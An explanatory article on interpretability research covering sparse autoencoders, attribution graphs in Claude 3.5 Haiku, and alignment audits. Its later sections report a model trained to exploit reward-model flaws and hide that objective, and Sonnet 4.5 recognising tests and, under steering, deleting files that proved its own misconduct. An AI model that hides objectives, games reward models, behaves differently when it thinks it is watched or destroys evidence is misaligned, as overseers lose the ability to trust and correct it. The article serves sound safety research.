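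The same caution applies to Claude's representations of itself. Questions such as "How do you feel?" activated features for ghosts, for being trapped, and for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They also activated a feature for statements that machines lack consciousness. A model could use any of these features to say that it has no feelings, so their activity doesn't show that it has feelings.

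### What the dictionaries leave out

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the predictions became. The dictionary of 4,096 features kept 79% of the improvement that the MLP layer provides, and the largest, with 131,072 features, kept 94.5%. They advised great caution with such percentages, because each further gain probably requires many more features than the last.

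The Sonnet dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often the concept appeared in the data. A dictionary would need around a billion live features to have an even chance of containing one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. A combination of features can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City.

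In the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah used San Francisco as an example to estimate how many features were missing. The largest dictionary had features for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, so there would have to be at least a hundred times as many features. He compared the missing ones to dark matter, which astronomers know about only from its effects. Templeton and colleagues thought that extracting every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet had.

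Olah's update also listed five hurdles that remained now that SAEs had made progress on superposition:

- *Missing features.* Some features may be too rare for any dictionary to find.
- *Cross-layer superposition.* A model can spread one feature over several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer sees only part of it. The team later trained transcoders and crosscoders that cover several layers.
- *Attention superposition.* Attention heads, like neurons, may each do parts of several jobs.
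- *Interference weights.* The useless connections between overlapping features make circuits harder to read.
- *Zooming out.* Even a complete list of features and circuits would not by itself explain the behaviour of the whole model.

Olah was still optimistic, because researchers could work on these problems in parallel, whereas superposition had held up almost everything that came after it.

A feature's label can also be misleading. It is fairly easy to check whether a concept is present when a feature fires, but much harder to check whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present. In the same update, Nicholas Turner and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 snippets of text for the concepts behind four of the Sonnet features. They found too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three did not match their labels perfectly, and they found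 some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic. A safety monitor that relied on a single "deception" feature could therefore miss many cases of deception.

### Whether the features belong to the model

An SAE will produce a dictionary from any set of activations, so researchers need some reason to believe that the features are the model's own. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They did test whether the SAE was merely picking up patterns in the text. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new features responded to single tokens, and the team could not sensibly interpret most of the rest. Training had therefore created structure in the original model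 that did not come from the text alone.

They also compared SAEs from the two transformers that differed only in their random seed. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that features are more reproducible than neurons, although using two models with the same design and training data is the easiest version of the test.

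Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with features they had defined themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they reported that three of the four leading types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Artificial data may be unlike a language model's activations, so these percentages may not carry over. But the Sonnet SAEs explained a similar share of the variance, at least 65%, so that figure can't count as evidence that they found the right features.

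The steering experiments are better evidence because they test a feature's effect directly. But they can only show that a direction influences the model in the expected way. Many nearby directions might have the same effect, and feature splitting makes it hard to say which of them, if any, the model uses as a unit. Golden Gate Claude would probably have behaved much the same with a slightly different direction for the bridge.

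### Tests on practical tasks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful for a task that people already cared about, detecting harmful requests. Some of these requests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property from a model's activations.

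Their training set contained 4,046 prompts, and they tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that the classifiers had not seen. They expected that a classifier based on a few meaningful features would do well on the new prompts, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns in the training set. The results on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, were the opposite:

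- Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts.
- A classifier based on a single SAE feature could not even fit the training set.
- A classifier with about 20 features did well on prompts like those in the training set, but distinctly worse on the new ones.
- Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost information that mattered for the task. SAEs did reveal that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers corrected this before making the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes, since they could otherwise have learned the formatting.

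Partly as a result, Smith and colleagues gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Other groups had also found that SAEs did poorly at steering and at removing knowledge from models, and the few successes seemed to them rather niche. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* SAEs at first looked promising for finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods achieved similar results. In a LessWrong post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers wrote that SAEs repeatedly seemed to have an advantage until the team tried hard to find a strong alternative. The two studies share two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so they are not fully independent, although the researchers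 had wanted SAEs to outperform the alternatives.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected to the choice of test. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a classifier generalise, because the test measures whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, and they might not. Marks thought a fairer test would have people read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one suggested SAEs had not found the right concepts. This could be because SAEs are poor or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

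Marks agreed that people who had hoped SAEs would give a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should now think less of them. Marks had never relied on that hope and was content to treat SAEs as a sophisticated way of clustering activations.

The number of labelled examples may explain some of the disagreement. Templeton and colleagues had also compared features with simple probes, but they made each probe from only the one or few examples they had used to find the feature. They could not interpret any of these probes, and most of them failed to steer the model even where features succeeded. The DeepMind team had thousands of examples. When researchers know what they are looking for and can collect enough examples, a linear probe takes less compute and is probably better. An SAE makes more sense when they don't yet know what to look for, as with the base64 feature for encoded text.

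### How the team uses SAEs in 2026

The interpretability team now uses SAEs mostly for that second kind of problem. According to the June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, researchers typically start with transcripts of a model behaving in a worrying way and look for important features that were active. These features often indicate a more general tendency, such as distress or evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). The team can then monitor other transcripts for the same features or include them in attribution graphs.

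Sparse autoencoders are still unwieldy to work with. They process one token at a time, so even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words rather than anything relevant to safety.

Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, working through the Anthropic Fellows Program, tried to reduce this volume by averaging the residual stream over each user or assistant turn and training an SAE on the averages. In one test on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the assistant had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features from an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

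The averaging also loses detail. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the features to pick the right turn from a set of ten, it succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary SAE and 74% with the averaged one. But 77% of the time, it judged that the averaged features described the whole turn more completely.

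## Tracing the computation behind single answers in Claude, 2025

A dictionary of features shows what a model represents at some point in its computation, but not how the model computed those features or how it uses them next. In March 2025 the interpretability team published a method for connecting features into a circuit for a single answer. The team used it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model at the time, finds a state capital, writes a rhyme, adds two numbers and decides whether it can answer a question.

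### Features that span several layers

A feature that a model computes early can stay in the residual stream for many layers, and a separate sparse autoencoder at each layer will find it again. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gave a hypothetical case in which two features combine over a few layers to form a third. Separate autoencoders would produce 13 features, and most of the connections between them would only show that a feature had persisted. The team proposed a crosscoder, a single dictionary that reads from and writes to several layers. In this case, it would ideally need only three features.

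On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder described the activations better than separate SAEs with the same total number of features, though it needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss. The direction of a typical feature also drifted substantially from layer to layer, so researchers can't follow a feature by looking for one fixed direction. The team warned that the crosscoder's simpler causal picture would probably differ from what the model does. *fmxcoders* (2026) later reported that features in standard crosscoders appear to span many layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively drive each feature's activation.

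### The cross-layer transcoder

An SAE reconstructs its input activations, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. Replacing the layer makes circuits much easier to trace, because the MLP's non-linear function no longer sits between earlier and later features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combined the two ideas in a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(l) is the residual stream at layer l and y(l) is the real output of that layer's MLP, then:

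*a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))*

*ŷ(l) = Σₖ D(k → l) a(k), for every layer k up to l*

The matrix E(l) computes how active each feature is, and D(k → l) holds what the features of layer k write at layer l. JumpReLU outputs zero up to a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

*loss = Σₗ |y(l) − ŷ(l)|² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c · |Dᵢ| · aᵢ)*

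Here |Dᵢ| is the length of feature i's decoder vectors joined into one vector, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, this penalty is closer to a count of the active features than the L1 penalty is.

The team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model averaged 88 active features per token and had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku averaged 235 active features and had an error of about 21.7%.

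### The replacement model

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder produces what the team calls a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best version chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by including only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, 50% is low for a replacement, partly because errors in early layers compound in later ones.

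To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a local replacement model. Unlike the first version, it adds back the transcoder's error at every layer and position as a fixed vector, and it freezes the attention patterns and layer normalisation scaling factors at their values in the original model. The local model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt because of these corrections, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

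Freezing the attention makes the influence of one feature on another linear, just as it made the remaining steps linear in the team's 2021 analysis of attention-only models.

### Edges, pruning and checks

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others while the model answered one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the possible outputs and the errors. An error node influences other nodes, but nobody can interpret it or trace where it came from. The strength of an edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is:

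*A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)*

*w(s → t) = Σₗ E(t)ᵀ J(l → t) D(s, l)*

Here a(s) is the source's activation, D(s, l) is the vector the source writes at layer l, and E(t) is the direction the target reads. J(l → t) is the matrix that carries a vector from layer l to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold is applied.

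Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so the edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 3 and an error node contributes −1, the total input to "say Austin" is 4. This is above the feature's threshold of 1, so "say Austin" is active at 4. Reversing the sign of the Texas feature's activation changes its edge to −2 and the total to 0, which is below the threshold, so the graph predicts that "say Austin" will switch off.

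Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of each edge and converts the edges into each node to shares that add up to one. In the example, Texas has a third of the influence on "say Austin". If "Dallas" has 60% of the influence on "Texas", the path from Dallas through Texas to "say Austin" has a strength of 0.6 × ⅓, or 0.2. If A is now the matrix of these shares, the sum over paths of every length is:

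*B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I*

The team keeps the nodes and edges that influence the output most. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In a prompt about an invented organisation's acronym, for example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but all that mattered was that the word starts with D.

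A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in the original model, usually by making their activations negative, and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. Across pairs of features, the graph's estimate of the earlier feature's influence on the later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature.

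Some of these checks are weaker than they look, because the team's procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. The team also tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues, who applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, considered changes in the model's actual output the best evidence, because those don't automatically agree with the graph.

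### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, consistent with a memorised link between the two cities. It also showed a longer path that identified the state first, in which Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain that answer. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes took a stronger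 intervention, so those features may fit the circuit less naturally.

One medical prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms but did not name a condition. Features for preeclampsia were active, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. When researchers suppressed those features, it instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented.

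### Rhymes planned a line ahead

When Haiku writes rhyming verse, it can represent possible rhymes before it begins a line. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break between the two lines. The researchers had expected Haiku to write most of the second line before choosing a rhyme, because it produces one token at a time.

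These features also affected the words leading up to "rabbit". They promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to prepare for "habit" instead. The researchers tried to steer the ending towards "green" at different positions and succeeded only at the line break.

In a random sample of 25 poems, Anthropic's researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

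### Two ways of adding at once

To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses two main paths in parallel. In the first, which estimates the size of the answer, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which finds the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two results together give 95.

When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found the same parallel paths in the graph for the prompt containing this question, so the explanation did not match the computation. They suggested the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to calculate them through a separate process that gives it no insight into its method.

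The step from two last digits to one works like an entry in an addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for it. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one amount that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. If f(a, b) is that input for a + b, then:

*f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)*

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need positive values for both terms on the left. At least one term on the right would then also be positive, so the feature could fire wrongly for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This means no feature can detect a sum from the two numbers in a single step. The model needs an intermediate step, such as a feature for "6 plus 9".

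When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place, while its estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact. But suppressing the features for the second number's 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6, so they cautioned against reading much into the exact digits.

The "6 plus 9" feature also appeared in text with no explicit sum. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped predict the year of publication, 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number. Replacing the feature with a "9 plus 9" feature changed the prediction to 1998.

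### Concepts shared across languages

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku used much of the same circuit to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on every version of the prompt. Other features tracked the language of the text and determined which word for "large" Haiku produced.

The researchers changed the operation, the word and the language separately. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, made the model produce a synonym in each language. Replacing "small" with "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Changing the language features changed only the language of the answer. But the synonym features had to be set to about four times their normal activation to take effect, which suggests that the graph showed only part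 of the mechanism.

The shared features often had stronger direct connections to English words, while answers in other languages depended more on features specific to those languages. The researchers concluded that Haiku's middle layers use concepts that aren't specific to any language, but that its default output is English.

### Why Claude sometimes invents an answer

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it can't find a record of him. The refusal comes from "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations with the assistant. For a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model can reply "basketball".

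When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed these features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes became uncertain. This helps explain an error Haiku made without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the features for known people were weakly active. Recognising the name was apparently enough to weaken the "can't answer" features, even though Haiku didn't know the answer. Suppressing the features for known people eventually made it decline to answer.

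Activating features for unfamiliar names failed to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions that did work were much stronger than the features' normal activity. The circuit is a plausible cause of hallucinations about names that a model half recognises, but the paper did not measure how many hallucinations arise this way.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. These cases show that a mechanism exists in certain contexts but don't establish that it is typical.

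Tracing can fail because of error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request to write malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't find out why the model refused. Tracing can also fail when an answer depends on inactive features, because a graph normally contains only active ones. The Jordan answer depends on "can't answer" features being inactive, and the researchers found that circuit by comparing prompts with known and unknown names.

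Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Twelve prompts that all led Haiku to output "during" had no "say during" feature in common. Grouping features by hand addresses this problem, but it takes time and probably loses information.

### The story behind the attention patterns

A graph built with attention frozen shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to that position. For an induction head that copies "Sally" after a second "Aunt", the graph shows only that an earlier "Sally" led to the later one. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that this limitation could be seen as a step back from the team's 2021 work. In a multiple-choice example, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list but did not show why Haiku chose it.

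In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues filled in much of this. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, an attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

*score(i, j) = Σ_f Σ_g a_f(i) a_g(j) · v_fᵀ QᵀK v_g + terms for biases and errors*

Here f indexes the features at the current position i, g indexes those at the earlier position j, and v is a feature's direction. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the head's attention.

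For the war question, the important attention heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on the text of the options, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing this feature on option B and adding it to another option changed the model's choice. Because of error nodes, the team could not fully trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

The team also found, unexpectedly, that Haiku didn't appear to work out a banana's colour before checking whether it was yellow. Some heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the two features were compatible, and others attended from "red" to "banana" because those features weren't. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in these heads' input changed the answer from "yes" to "no". The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model calculated the sum first.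 The model may therefore check answers with a different mechanism from the one it uses to produce them.

Kamath and colleagues had to give up transcoders in these graphs to find out which head carries each connection, because the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They used SAEs at every layer instead, which leaves only one attention step to consider at a time but makes the connections through MLP layers non-linear again. Their method also explains attention scores rather than attention itself. Because positions compete for attention, researchers still have to look by hand for whatever kept a head from attending elsewhere.

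### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder could match an MLP layer's output without computing it the same way, just as two sorting programs can produce the same order by different methods. Olah (2025) built such a case in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. The original model uses two neurons per number to compute the absolute value of each number in a list, which is the obvious method from the team's 2022 toy models.

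A transcoder trained on random lists learned this solution. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this list and output the whole answer. The original model has no such mechanism, because it processes each number separately.

The sparsity penalty makes this mistake more likely, because using one feature for the whole list incurs a smaller penalty than using three for its separate numbers. The error would be hard to notice on the training data because the outputs there are right, but the transcoder could behave differently from the model on new inputs. Olah reduced the problem by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. This removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah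 doubted that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where superposition probably blurs those responses, and asked readers to treat the note as preliminary.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that, in a toy model that computes logical functions in several steps, cross-layer transcoders sometimes replaced a long chain of steps with a sum of single steps. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible example in 2025. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid how the city and country features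 reinforced each other.

This flaw would tend to hide intermediate steps rather than add false ones, so it gives little reason to doubt the Texas step. It is a better reason to doubt the direct path from Dallas to Austin, which could be partly an artifact of the transcoder.

### Open tools and an outside replication

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for making attribution graphs on open models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library through the Anthropic Fellows program. Decode Research built an interface on its website, Neuronpedia, where users can make graphs without running a model themselves. The first release supported Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

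Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind later published a joint report on the method. By then, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported that Gemma-2-2B also has both a path from Dallas to Austin through Texas and a direct one. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than single-layer ones, but not dramatically.

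Goodfire chose a harder test, a task whose mechanism researchers had already partly worked out. GPT-2 Small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, which matched tokens with 59% accuracy.

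The transcoder produced useful features without the laborious experiments of the earlier study, but they explained the computation less neatly. One promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11. A third, one of the more influential, promoted small numbers, which seems wrong for the task. Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt, and thought that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

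Features that work for only one or a few inputs, such as the "6 plus 9" feature in Haiku, look like entries in a table. Other researchers have evidence that language models store numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. According to the joint report, transcoders can "shatter" such geometry because their training rewards preserving information, not shape. Ameisen and colleagues saw less of a conflict and thought Haiku's features showed roughly the same method at high and low precision. The interventions show that the addition features matter, but they don't establish whether a table is the best description of how the model adds.

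### Counting characters on a curve

In October 2025 the team studied a case where it could describe the same computation both ways. Many documents break lines at a fixed width, and Haiku learns where the next break belongs even though it receives only tokens and can't see the page. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

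The task requires the line limit, the current length of the line, and the length of the next word. If the limit is 50 characters and the line has 42, there are 8 left. The word "aluminum" and the space before it need 9, so the model should start a new line.

Attribution graphs gave the team its first view of these steps. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried probes and interventions, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The graphs pointed to features for the current position, the line width and the characters remaining. Ten features covered the current position, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. They resemble place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

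The ten features approximate a continuous curve. The researchers averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between the averages. Within those dimensions, the counts form a twisting curve, partly like a helix. A separate dimension for each count would take too many dimensions, while a straight line would not separate nearby counts enough. A linear probe still predicted the count accurately, with an R² of 0.985, so a good probe result doesn't prove that a model stores a quantity along a line.

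Certain attention heads compare the current position in the line with the line's width. They rotate one curve to line up with the other at a particular offset, so they respond when roughly that many characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate of the remaining space. The model represents this estimate and the length of the planned next word in nearly separate dimensions, where a simple boundary divides words that fit from words that don't.

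Removing the dimensions that represent the character count made the model's predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. When the researchers replaced the representation of the count in a 42-character line with the average representation for another count, they changed whether the model broke the line. They could also disrupt the model's counting with character sequences that diverted the attention of the relevant heads, and they compared these sequences to visual illusions.

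This account is among the most complete that the team has given of a behaviour in a production model, but the researchers had to know which quantity to look for. Gurnee and colleagues described a "complexity tax" on dictionary features, which break one smooth object into many pieces and interactions. The geometric description avoids this fragmentation when researchers can identify the right curve, but finding it takes them a lot of time, and concepts less orderly than a character count may have no obvious curve.

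*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the pattern holds for bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. Similar curves appeared when a model could compute the quantity from individual tokens. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

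## Auditing models and translating their activations into text, 2025 and 2026

An attribution graph explains how a model reaches one answer. Before releasing a model, a company also wants to know, more broadly, whether it might behave badly in ways nobody has thought to test. Anthropic calls a systematic investigation of this question an alignment audit. In March 2025 its interpretability and alignment teams practised on a model that some of their members had deliberately given a fault. Later that year they began to look inside models about to be released.

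### A model trained to hide its objective

Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second AI that scores their answers in imitation of human judges. A chatbot with information about the reward model's flaws could exploit them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how researchers built such a chatbot. They invented 52 flaws, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents about these flaws. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it also exploited others. The documents described all these behaviours as favoured by reward models, and nothing else connected them, so the model had apparently learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it never to reveal this objective.

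Four teams investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to flaws in reward models and list those flaws. Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The fourth had no training data and was the only team that failed. The others made their breakthrough when they found the few documents that described the flaws. They could then read the list or ask the model for it.

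On the fastest team, one researcher needed 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until one led to the documents. Anthropic's researchers first thought they had extracted knowledge that the model was concealing. They then tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. Using the same sentence as the query, they found the documents equally well, probably because the sentence and the documents are both about AI behaving in unintended ways.

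Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did better when the auditor started from the behaviour itself, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for a recipe like that only returns more recipes. But SAE features for reward-model flaws were active while the model wrote the recipe, and the researchers turned these features on and off to show that they caused the model to add chocolate. Anthropic still concluded that the exercise did not show whether interpretability helps in real audits, where there may be no small set of documents that explains the fault.

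Audits also take a lot of researchers' time, and nobody can be sure that an audit has caught everything. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers gave both problems as reasons to automate audits. Other researchers can now practise auditing on similar models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open version of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models in *AuditBench*, with hidden behaviours that the models don't disclose when asked.

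### Suppressing the recognition of tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in invented situations where it has a chance to do harm. During its training in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increasingly wrote that such a situation looked like a test, and in those cases it rarely did anything harmful. Researchers could discard the runs in which it wrote this, but that would not help if the model also recognised tests without mentioning them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes how the team investigated this problem in what Anthropic believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release.

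The team trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early snapshot with the final model. Several of the features that strengthened most on the test scenarios related to fake or fictional content. One activates on fabricated terms and false statements, and another on machine-generated filler text. On ordinary documents, feature activations hardly changed.

To test whether these representations affected behaviour, the team chose 14 directions in the model's activations, ten of which were SAE features. The team computed the other four from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activation for "The following is a real scenario" from the one for "The following is a fictional scenario". It then steered the model away from one direction at a time in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour.

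| Model | Share of scenarios with harmful actions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, random features suppressed | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, a test-related direction suppressed | 0% to 8–9%, mostly 5% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model | about 11% |

The unaltered model voiced suspicion in more than 80% of the scenarios, and suppressing any of the 14 directions made this much less common. The random features serve as a control, because a strong enough disturbance might make any model misbehave. In one scenario, the model could delete files that proved its own misconduct. It normally refused, without mentioning a test, but it deleted them when one of the directions was suppressed. The model may therefore have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so.

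The effect depended on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, harmful actions rose from none to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, harmful actions stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's better behaviour. The researchers found no sign that the model was trying to fool them, and suspected that recognising a test makes its ethical principles more prominent.

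The directions might represent ethical behaviour as well as recognition of tests, though the prompt pairs contain no mention of right or wrong. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. Without steering, the strength of the features only weakly predicted which runs of an earlier snapshot would go wrong.

A score of zero on such tests therefore doesn't reliably predict a rate of zero in real use. The 8–9% figure doesn't predict real use either, since no user will suppress these directions. But the experiment gives evaluators a way to check how much a good result depends on the model noticing the test. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its recognising the tests (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished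 evaluations from real use, though this had so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

### Activation oracles

With SAEs, researchers still have to work out what each feature means. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained a language model, the oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. Most of the team came from outside Anthropic. A researcher inserts the activations into the oracle's first layer and asks a question in plain English, such as "What is the secret word?" The oracle learns from questions with known answers. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that the training data contains about a million examples, of which 600,000 ask for the words just before or after a position in a document.

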